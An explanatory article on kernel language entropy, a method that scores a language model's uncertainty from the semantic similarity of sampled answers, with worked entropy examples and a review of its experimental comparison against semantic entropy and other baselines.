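# Kernel language entropy: estimating a language model's uncertainty from the similarity of its answers

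## Measuring uncertainty by comparing sampled answers

Kernel language entropy (KLE) is a method for estimating how uncertain a large language model is about its answer to a question. The model answers the question several times, and a second, smaller model rates how close each pair of answers is in meaning. The von Neumann entropy, a formula from quantum physics, then turns those ratings into a single number. Alexander Nikitin and Pekka Marttinen of Aalto University and Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford presented the method in *Kernel Language Entropy* at NeurIPS 2024. They intended it to detect hallucinations, which are fluent outputs that are false or unsupported. KLE generalizes an older score called semantic entropy and reuses most of its method.

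### Why uncertainty can reveal a hallucination

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. These answers mostly agree if the training text established the correct one, and tend to differ if it did not.

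In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They argue that later training does not fix this, because most benchmarks award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

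A language model's wording often doesn't show that it is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key reference removed. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in correct ones (11.1%), but 75.3% of wrong answers had none. Asking the same question again and checking whether the answer changes can give information about uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show.

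Comparing sampled answers exposes only some errors. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a "confabulation" as a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer "KRAS G12C" (correct) on one run and "KRAS G12D" (incorrect) on the next. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text repeats it every time, so its answers look as consistent as correct ones. "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Sebastian Farquhar said of semantic entropy in a University of Oxford news release (2024). The same limit applies to KLE and any other score based on disagreement between samples. The KLE experiments nevertheless count every answer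 that doesn't match the reference answer as a hallucination, so consistent errors lower the measured performance.

To use an uncertainty score, an operator picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues describe in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). The system can then withhold the flagged answer or pass the question to a human expert, which are the two uses Nikitin and colleagues have in mind. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the 20 most uncertain answers include 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Withholding those 20 also removes five correct answers, which leaves 65 correct out of 80 and raises accuracy from 70% to 81%.

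### Entropy over token sequences

The standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is comes from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, their Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one outcome has probability 1. Two equally likely outcomes give 0.69 nats, and ten give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten outcomes.

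The most direct way to apply this to a language model is to treat every possible token sequence as a separate outcome. For a question $x$, the probability of a sequence $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The entropy of that distribution is the predictive entropy:

$$U(x) = -\sum_s p(s \mid x)\log p(s \mid x)$$

There are too many possible sequences to compute this sum, so researchers sample some answers and average their negative log-probabilities. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another factor below one, so long answers look improbable, and therefore uncertain, whatever their content. Researchers often correct for this by dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, although Farquhar and colleagues concede that this has little theoretical justification.

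A worse problem is that predictive entropy treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", with the same probability, the entropy is still 0.94 nats, even though the model now puts 90% of its probability on Paris. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy reduces it to 0.33 nats.

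### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in a *Nature* paper, uses this addition to measure entropy over meanings instead of strings of tokens. The difficulty is getting a computer to decide which strings share a meaning.

The first step is to sample several answers to the same question, typically ten. The sampling temperature, which controls how often less probable tokens are drawn, matters somewhat. Answers hardly vary at a low temperature, and raising it makes them more varied but worse. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on trivia questions at an intermediate value of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and did not find the method very sensitive to such details. Farquhar and colleagues also drew a separate answer at 0.1 to represent the model's best attempt, and judged correctness on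 that answer.

The next step uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to test whether two answers mean the same thing. An NLI model takes two texts and labels the pair as entailment (the first implies the second), contradiction or neutral. Two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. Both directions matter because "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the second doesn't entail the first, since it doesn't give the exact date. The model also receives the question, because an answer such as "Paris" makes no claim without it. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of labeling. On 300 pairs that they labeled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time for one dataset and 95.5% for another. Farquhar and colleagues chose to prompt GPT-3.5 to do the same job.

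The algorithm then builds the groups greedily. It compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, adds the answer to the first group where the two-way test succeeds, and starts a new group if the test fails for every group. One comparison per group is enough provided equivalence is transitive, so that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C.

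Finally, the probability of a group $C$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, rescaled so that all the groups together sum to one. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{C} p(C \mid x)\log p(C \mid x)$$

This formula still needs token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy does without them, by taking each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability. Say a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times, and six answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and

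$$-(0.6\log 0.6 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers that all meant Canberra would score 0, however the model had phrased them.

Access to the model determines whether one can compute the first version or only the second. Kang and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where the user sees only the output text, from gray-box access, which adds partial signals such as token probabilities, and white-box access, which includes the model's internal states. Many others, including Nikitin and colleagues, use only "black-box" and "white-box" and count token probabilities as white-box access. Under either scheme, discrete semantic entropy and the main form of KLE are black-box methods. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they used the discrete version to check 150 claims from biographies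 that GPT-4 had written. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested were open-weight, but the commercial service they used to query them returned empty probability fields on every call.

### How researchers grade an uncertainty score

The usual metric for an uncertainty score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one, and random scoring gives 0.5.

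If two wrong answers have scores of 1.37 and 0.50, and three correct answers have scores of 0, 0.33 and 0.90, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer at 1.37 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the one at 0.50 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. This also means that an operator can't use a high AUROC to decide where to put the threshold.

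The unprompted hedging that Sadi and colleagues recorded scores 0.56 by this measure, barely above chance. Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy averages 0.790 across 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for length-normalized predictive entropy. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones, so the absolute figures may not carry over. The comparison between the two entropy scores is more informative, because both were tested on the same questions and models, and they differ mainly in whether they count rewordings as disagreement.

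Results from Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the signal comes partly from the number of distinct meanings among the sampled answers. They gave trivia questions to OPT, an older open model with 30 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each. The answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. On a second dataset, where the model could consult a passage of text, the count gave 0.66 and semantic entropy 0.77. Both measures therefore depend heavily on grouping the answers correctly by meaning.

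### What all-or-nothing grouping misses

Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups by meaning but doesn't account for how similar the groups are. In an example from Nikitin and colleagues, it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house".

The paper's main example is the question "Which scientists contributed to probability theory?" Two language models each give ten answers, which fall into three groups with the same probabilities for both models. The first model's groups have little to do with each other, while the second model's are closely related and suggest that Kolmogorov and Laplace are good answers, so a person would trust the second model more. Semantic entropy is the same for both models because its formula uses the sizes of the groups but not their content. If each model's answers split six, three and one, both have a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats, the same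 as in the example about the Australian capital.

Related answers can end up in separate groups because the test requires each to entail the other. An answer that names Kolmogorov and Laplace entails one that names only Kolmogorov, but not the other way round, so the test fails. The same happens when answers give a date with different precision. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, where some sampled answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The algorithm put them in different groups, and semantic entropy marked a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Nikitin and colleagues show a similar case from a set of real Google queries. Llama 2 answered correctly, but the test found only two of the sampled answers equivalent, so semantic entropy was high. They found this case by looking for questions on which semantic entropy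 and KLE disagreed most, so it doesn't show how common the fault is. The fault should be more common with longer answers, which have more room for small differences in detail.

KLE either compares answers without grouping them or keeps the groups and also measures how similar they are to each other. In the paper's own experiments, it usually did better than semantic entropy at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty scores than correct ones. But counting similarity can hide important disagreements. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" differ by one letter, and sotorasib targets only the first. If the similarity measure rated them as nearly identical, the uncertainty score would fall even when the disagreement was the only warning of a wrong answer.

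## How KLE turns similarities into an entropy

KLE starts with the same sampled answers as semantic entropy and the same kind of NLI model. Semantic entropy uses the model's labels only to decide whether two answers belong in the same group. KLE turns each pair's labels into a number, arranges the numbers in a matrix and computes an entropy from it. Nikitin and colleagues describe several ways to build the matrix, and their main version uses a heat kernel.

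### From labels to a graph

The NLI model compares every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 90 comparisons for ten answers. An entailment label counts as 1, a neutral label as 0.5 and a contradiction as 0. The weight $W_{ij}$ between answers $i$ and $j$ is the sum over the two directions, so it ranges from 0 if each contradicts the other to 2 if they entail each other. For example, "Kolmogorov and Laplace" entails "Kolmogorov", but the reverse direction is neutral, so the pair gets 1.5.

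The answers and weights form a graph, with a node for each answer and an edge for each pair whose weight is above zero. The next step is to compute its Laplacian,

$$L = D - W$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix and $D_{ii}$ is the total weight of all the edges at answer $i$. Each row of $L$ therefore has that total on the diagonal and the individual weights, with a minus sign, everywhere else.

### Letting heat spread

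The Laplacian describes how heat would flow through the graph if the edges were metal rods and heavier edges conducted better. The heat kernel is the result after a time $t$:

$$K_t = e^{-tL}$$

If one unit of heat starts on answer $i$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount that has reached answer $j$ by time $t$. At $t = 0$ the heat has not moved, so every answer is similar only to itself. After a very long time, the heat has spread evenly over all the answers connected to $i$, regardless of the weights. Between these extremes, the matrix measures how similar the answers are.

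If answers A and C contradict each other but B is compatible with both, some heat still travels from A to C through B. KLE therefore doesn't need to assume, as semantic entropy's grouping does, that equivalence is transitive.

The matrix then needs scaling so that its diagonal sums to one. For $N$ answers, KLE replaces each entry by

$$K(i,j) \leftarrow \frac{K(i,j)}{N\sqrt{K(i,i)\,K(j,j)}}$$

which makes every diagonal entry $1/N$. The result is what Nikitin and colleagues call a semantic kernel: a symmetric matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues and a diagonal that sums to one.

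### The von Neumann entropy

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector whose direction it doesn't change. A symmetric $N \times N$ matrix has $N$ of them, counting repeats, and they add up to the sum of its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a semantic kernel are therefore non-negative numbers that sum to one, like probabilities. The von Neumann entropy is their Shannon entropy:

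$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

The two-answer case shows why this entropy measures disagreement. If the answers have similarity $s$, on a scale where an answer's similarity to itself is 1, the semantic kernel has 0.5 on the diagonal and $s/2$ off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Unrelated answers ($s=0$) give two eigenvalues of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, the same as two equally likely outcomes. With $s=0.5$, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Identical answers ($s=1$) give eigenvalues of 1 and 0, so the entropy is zero.

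Physicists use the formula for quantum systems whose exact state is unknown, and call matrices of this kind density matrices. By analogy, Nikitin and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of pure "semantic meanings", though the calculation doesn't depend on this analogy.

With more answers, the eigenvalues reflect how well connected the graph is. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026), which adapts KLE to individual tokens, explains why. The Laplacian $L$ always has an eigenvalue of zero, and its second-smallest eigenvalue is a standard measure of connectivity. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $L$ becomes $e^{-t\mu}$ in the heat kernel. If the graph is well connected, every $\mu$ but the first is large, so one eigenvalue dominates the kernel and the entropy is low. If the graph splits into separate pieces, several of the kernel's eigenvalues stay large and the entropy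 is high.

### An example with ten answers

Suppose every pair among ten answers has the same weight $w$. The Laplacian then has the eigenvalue 0 once and $10w$ nine times. With Nikitin and colleagues' default of $t = 0.3$, the heat kernel has the eigenvalue 1 once and $e^{-3w}$ nine times. All its diagonal entries are equal, so scaling just divides the eigenvalues by their sum.

If all the answers contradict each other, $w = 0$ and all ten eigenvalues are 1. Scaling makes them 0.1 each, so the entropy is at its maximum, $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats.

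If all the labels are neutral, $w = 1$ and $e^{-3} = 0.0498$. The eigenvalues sum to 1.448, so after scaling there is one of 0.691 and nine of 0.0344. The entropy is

$$-0.691\ln 0.691 - 9 \times 0.0344 \ln 0.0344 = 0.26 + 1.04 = 1.30 \text{ nats}$$

If all the answers entail each other, $w = 2$ and $e^{-6} = 0.0025$. The largest scaled eigenvalue is then 0.978, and the entropy is 0.15 nats. The entropy is above zero because the heat has not spread quite evenly after a time of 0.3.

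Semantic entropy is 2.30 nats for both the contradictory and the neutral answers, because no two answers in either group are equivalent. It is 0 for the equivalent answers.

The same calculation works for less uniform cases, such as the ten answers about the Australian capital that fall into groups of six, three and one. If answers within a group entail each other and answers in different groups contradict each other, KLE is 1.45 nats. If the labels between groups are instead neutral, as they might be for lists of scientists who contributed to probability theory, KLE falls to 0.70 nats.

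| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (nats) | KLE, heat kernel, t = 0.3 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All contradict each other | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| All neutral | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| All entail each other | 0 | 0.15 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 that contradict each other | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Groups of 6, 3 and 1 with neutral labels between them | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The two scores can rank questions in opposite orders. Semantic entropy is far higher for ten neutral answers than for three contradictory groups (2.30 against 0.90), while KLE is slightly lower (1.30 against 1.45). Which ranking is better depends on why the answers are labeled neutral. They may add different correct details, in which case the lower KLE score is appropriate, but they may also be unrelated guesses that happen not to conflict.

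Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) ran into the second problem in *Generating with Confidence*, when they compared two ways to get a similarity from an NLI model: the probability of entailment, which gives a neutral pair no credit, and one minus the probability of contradiction, which gives it full credit. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of these answers contradict each other, so the second similarity indicated low uncertainty although most of them were poor. The first indicated high uncertainty, and it also did better across their experiments. KLE's 0.5 for a neutral label is halfway between the two.

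### Choosing the time

The value of $t$ determines how much agreement it takes to lower the score. At $t = 0$, every set of ten answers scores 2.30 nats. At $t = 1$, the ten neutral answers would score 0.004 nats, which is hard to distinguish from the score for perfect agreement.

Nikitin and colleagues propose two ways to choose $t$. The first is to try several values on questions with known answers and keep the best. The second, which they recommend for picking defaults, needs no labeled data. It starts from a graph without edges, adds edges step by step until the graph is dense, and plots the entropy at each step. They call the result an entropy convergence plot. When $t$ is large, the entropy drops to zero after only a few edges, so large values are unsuitable. Any value that avoids this early drop is a candidate.

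Tuning the parameters made little difference in the paper's tests. KLE with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 combinations of model and dataset with tuned parameters, and in 68% with the defaults.

The default is less portable than this suggests, because its effect depends on details that vary between implementations, such as the number of answers. In the uniform example, the exponent is $tNw$, so 20 neutral answers score 0.32 nats at $t = 0.3$, whereas ten score 1.30. Scores from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable.

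Implementations also differ in how they combine the two NLI directions. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) average them instead of adding them, which halves every weight and has the same effect as halving $t$. With $t$ still at 0.3, averaging would give ten equivalent answers an entropy of 1.30 nats instead of 0.15.

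The choice of Laplacian affects the entropy too. Nikitin and colleagues also allow a normalized version, which divides each weight by the total weights of the two answers it connects. With this version, most of the difference between neutral and entailing answers in the uniform example cancels out, and both cases score about 2.30 nats at $t = 0.3$. Using the normalized Laplacian therefore requires a much larger $t$.

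### Other kernels

The Matérn kernel is an alternative to the heat kernel with two parameters, a length scale $\kappa$ and a smoothness $\nu$:

$$K_{\nu\kappa} = \left(\frac{2\nu}{\kappa^2} I + L\right)^{-\nu}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. As the Laplacian's eigenvalues grow, the kernel's eigenvalues shrink as a power law instead of exponentially, so agreement lowers the score less. With the default $\nu = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, ten answers score 2.30 nats if they all contradict each other, 1.99 if they are neutral and 1.68 if they are equivalent. The narrower range by itself doesn't affect AUROC. As $\nu$ grows, the scaled eigenvalues approach those of the heat kernel.

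KLE-c applies the method to groups of equivalent answers instead of single answers. It forms the groups as semantic entropy does, and the weight between two groups is the sum of the weights between their members. The matrix is smaller, so it takes less computation to process and is easier to read. But the scaling step gives every group the same diagonal entry, however many answers it contains. Two contradictory groups therefore score 0.69 nats whether the ten answers split five to five or nine to one. Nikitin and colleagues also tested versions that account for group size by combining the KLE-c matrix with the groups' probabilities.

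Their other main version, $K_{\text{FULL}}$, mixes the heat kernel with a matrix $K_{\text{SE}}$ whose entropy is exactly the semantic entropy:

$$K_{\text{FULL}} = \alpha K_{\text{HEAT}} + (1-\alpha)K_{\text{SE}}$$

The default for $\alpha$ is 0.5. A mixture of two semantic kernels is a semantic kernel, and its entropy is at least the weighted average of their entropies. If $K_{\text{SE}}$ uses group probabilities computed from token probabilities, the method is no longer black-box.

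A semantic kernel doesn't have to come from an NLI model. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) computes the von Neumann entropy from distances between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. The paper also cautions that entropy estimates from a finite number of answers are biased, which applies equally to KLE.

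### KLE as a generalization of semantic entropy

Nikitin and colleagues prove by construction that for any grouping of the answers there is a semantic kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy.

The answers fall into groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$, where group $C_i$ has $m_i$ answers and probability $p_i$. We order the answers so that members of the same group are next to each other, then build a matrix with $p_i/m_i$ in every entry of the square block for group $C_i$ and zeros outside the blocks.

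Multiplying a block by a vector of ones adds up $m_i$ copies of $p_i/m_i$ in each row, which gives $p_i$ times the same vector. So $p_i$ is an eigenvalue. Any vector whose entries sum to zero becomes zero, which accounts for the other $m_i - 1$ eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of its blocks taken together, namely $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and zeros. They are non-negative and sum to one, so the matrix is a semantic kernel, and since $0 \log 0$ counts as zero,

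$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i = SE(x)$$

In the Australian example, every entry in the three blocks is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 nats. The proof for KLE-c is even shorter because it needs only a diagonal matrix of group probabilities.

The theorem establishes that some kernel reproduces semantic entropy, but it need not be the heat kernel. In the table, the heat kernel at $t = 0.3$ gives 1.45 or 0.70 nats for the same split of six, three and one, whereas semantic entropy is 0.90. The heat kernel comes close in one case, when answers in the same group entail each other and answers in different groups contradict each other. As $t$ grows, the scaled heat kernel then approaches the block matrix, with each group's share of the answers as its probability. But a single neutral label between two groups lets heat pass between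 them, and they eventually count as one group.

The theorem shows that KLE can make distinctions that semantic entropy can't, such as the one between 1.45 and 0.70, but it doesn't imply that KLE predicts errors better. Only experiments can show whether those distinctions track correctness, which depends on the NLI labels and the kernel.

### Earlier measures built on the same ideas

Nikitin and colleagues credit Lin and colleagues with a similar graph of answers. The earlier method also computes eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ for $m$ answers, but from the normalized Laplacian, and it adds them up without an entropy:

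$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0,\, 1-\lambda_k)$$

If every pair of answers is either equivalent or unrelated, this sum is the number of distinct meanings. With graded similarities, it is a continuous version of that count. Lin and colleagues got slightly more than 2 for a question about Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters's band, and almost 6 for one about the singer Kathleen Ferrier's cause of death, where the answers varied more. Unlike KLE, the count doesn't depend on how many answers share each meaning, so ten answers split 6, 3, 1 among three meanings give 3, and so do ten split 4, 3, 3.

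They also tested the average dissimilarity between answers and a measure of how far the answers lie from their center. The three measures performed similarly, and the choice of similarity function mattered more than the choice of measure. This suggests that KLE's results could also depend more on the NLI labels than on the entropy formula.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) earlier used the same entropy formula to measure the diversity of any collection of items, such as images or molecules. The Vendi score is the exponential of the von Neumann entropy of a scaled similarity matrix, so KLE is the logarithm of a Vendi score. Exponentiating KLE gives an effective number of different answers, which is 10 for the contradictory set, 3.7 for the neutral one and 1.2 for the equivalent one.

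Friedman and Dieng also proved most of the results needed for the generalization theorem. They showed that merging identical items leaves the score unchanged. They also showed that if a collection consists of completely dissimilar parts, its entropy is the Shannon entropy of the parts' relative sizes plus the average of the parts' own entropies, weighted by size. If the items within each part are identical, the second term is zero and the remaining Shannon entropy is discrete semantic entropy.

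### Reading the score

A KLE score ranks questions by how much their sampled answers disagree. LM-Polygraph is a software library of uncertainty scores. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy* follows the steps above with $t = 0.3$ and by default divides the result by $\ln N$, which puts the score between 0 and 1. The three uniform examples then score 1.00, 0.56 and 0.07. The division doesn't change the ranking as long as every question has the same number of answers. The result is still not a probability of error, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean a 56% chance that the answer is wrong.

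Wang and Zhang call confidence scores calibrated when, for example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. They list KLE among the methods that don't directly produce such scores. An operator who needs them can collect questions with known answers and record how often the model is wrong at each level of KLE's score. Lin and colleagues found that a simple correction of this kind worked for their own measures.

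KLE also gives one score per question rather than one per answer. If nine sampled answers agree and the tenth contradicts them, the score is the same whichever of the ten the user sees. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in a particular answer, and two of their measures provide both.

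## The authors' experiment on 60 model and dataset pairs

Nikitin and colleagues tested whether KLE's finer distinctions help predict errors by running it on 60 combinations of language model and dataset. They compared it with five other uncertainty scores and counted how often each score beat the others.

### Models, questions and grading

The 12 models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion, each in two versions. One was the base model and the other was instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further to follow requests.

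Two of the five datasets, TriviaQA and SQuAD, test general knowledge. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, and BioASQ covers biology and medicine ("What is the purpose of Macropinocytosis?"). SVAMP contains word problems for schoolchildren. In one, Steven has 14 peaches, Jake has 6 fewer than Steven and 3 more than Jill, and the model has to work out that Jill has 5. Some of the datasets come with passages that contain the answers. The researchers left these out because they would have made the questions too easy, but kept the stories in SVAMP.

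The authors prompted each model to answer in "a single brief but complete sentence". For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the uncertainty scores, and one more at temperature 0.1. A separate model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, graded that last answer against the reference answer.

The NeurIPS version of the paper adds a check of this grader. It agreed with human raters on 90% of 100 cases, and with GPT-4 on 95% of the answers that Llama 2 70B Chat gave to TriviaQA. If the 10% disagreement with human raters came from random mistakes by the grader, and half of all answers were correct, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.82. Such mistakes shrink the gaps between AUROC scores but don't change their order.

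Systematic grading mistakes could change how the methods compare. For example, a grader that rejected correct answers for containing extra details would make semantic entropy look better, because semantic entropy tends to be high when the sampled answers differ in detail. The KLE experiment used only one judge model. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) warns that judge models can be biased even when they agree closely with people, and proposes averaging the verdicts of several.

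### The competing scores

The five baselines were semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy, predictive entropy, P(True) and embedding regression. The last two don't measure disagreement between samples.

P(True) has the model judge its own answer. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the prompt lists the sampled answers, presents the most probable one as the proposed answer and asks whether it is (a) true or (b) false. The confidence score is the probability the model assigns to "a". The prompt also includes up to 20 worked examples from questions with known answers.

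Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer. It requires labeled questions and access to the model's internals, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed worse when the training questions came from a different dataset. Embedding regression failed on four of the five datasets with the base version of Llama 2 13B because the training answers were either all correct or all wrong. Nikitin and colleagues scored these cases as zero, so KLE won them automatically. Excluding them barely changes KLE's win rate against embedding regression, which goes from 53 of 60 comparisons to 49 of 56.

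### The area under the accuracy-rejection curve

Besides AUROC, the experiment used a metric that measures how much a system gains by refusing to answer questions it is uncertain about. The metric comes from medical classification, where making no prediction can be safer than making an unreliable one. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed plotting a classifier's accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases it rejects. In the earlier example of withholding 20 of 100 answers, the curve starts at 70% accuracy and passes through 81% at a rejection rate of 20%.

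The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is the average height of this curve over all rejection rates. As Lin and colleagues point out, a random score leaves accuracy unchanged, so its AUARC is the model's ordinary accuracy $a$. A perfect score would reject every wrong answer first. When a share $k$ of the questions remained, the accuracy would be $a/k$ until only correct answers were left and 1 from then on, which gives an area of

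$$\int_0^a 1\,dk + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{k}\,dk = a(1-\ln a)$$

For a model with 70% accuracy, AUARC therefore runs from 0.70 for a random score to 0.95 for a perfect one. AUARC is only useful for comparing uncertainty scores on the same model and dataset. With Llama 2 70B Chat, KLE has an AUARC of 0.92 on BioASQ and 0.51 on Natural Questions, largely because the model answers more of the BioASQ questions correctly.

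A score with a larger area can still be worse at a particular rejection rate. In one test by Nadeem and colleagues, one classifier was 87% accurate and another 85% when neither rejected any cases, but the second was more accurate when both rejected half. An operator who can reject only 10% of questions should compare the curves at 10%.

### Win rates

The table shows how often the heat-kernel version of KLE had the higher score. Nikitin and colleagues count a higher score on at least 62% of the 60 pairs as statistically significant (p < 0.05 in a binomial test).

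| KLE (heat kernel) against | AUROC, all 60 pairs | AUARC, all 60 pairs | AUROC, 30 instruction-tuned pairs | AUROC, 30 base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 72% | 70% | 93% | 50% |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 77% | 93% | 90% | 63% |
| P(True) | 83% | 75% | 90% | 77% |
| Predictive entropy | 90% | 92% | 97% | 83% |
| Embedding regression | 88% | 90% | 93% | 83% |

These figures are for KLE with tuned settings. For every dataset except SVAMP, the researchers chose those settings using 100 labeled questions, whereas semantic entropy has no comparable settings to tune. With the default settings, KLE's AUARC win rate against semantic entropy was 62%, which barely reaches the threshold.

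KLE's entire advantage over semantic entropy comes from the instruction-tuned models, where it won 28 of 30 comparisons, compared with 15 of 30 on base models. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's token probabilities less reliable, which hurts semantic entropy but not the heat-kernel version of KLE, which doesn't use them. As support, they note that discrete semantic entropy, which doesn't use them either, did better than the ordinary version on instruction-tuned models.

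This can't be the whole explanation, because KLE also beat discrete semantic entropy in 27 of the 30 instruction-tuned pairs. It did so in 19 of the 30 base-model pairs, which would not be significant even if the pairs were independent. For base models, the researchers recommend versions that include token probabilities, such as $K_{\text{FULL}}$. $K_{\text{FULL}}$ beat semantic entropy in 18 of those 30 pairs, which isn't significant either.

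### Scores for the two largest chat models

A win rate counts a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.1. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy in 70% of the 60 pairs, for instance, yet with Llama 2 70B Chat the two never differ by more than 0.01. The paper therefore also gives detailed scores for its two largest instruction-tuned models:

| AUROC | KLE (heat kernel) | Semantic entropy | P(True) |
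|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | | | |
| BioASQ | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| SVAMP | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| **Falcon 40B Instruct** | | | |
| BioASQ | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| SVAMP | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

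The error margins range from 0.01 to 0.04. KLE's average lead over semantic entropy is 0.09 with Llama and 0.04 with Falcon. With Falcon on Natural Questions, semantic entropy is slightly ahead.

P(True) comes much closer to KLE with Llama, within 0.02 on every dataset except TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues observed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models, so this small gap may matter more for larger models than KLE's 83% win rate does. KLE still has the practical advantage of needing neither token probabilities nor worked examples.

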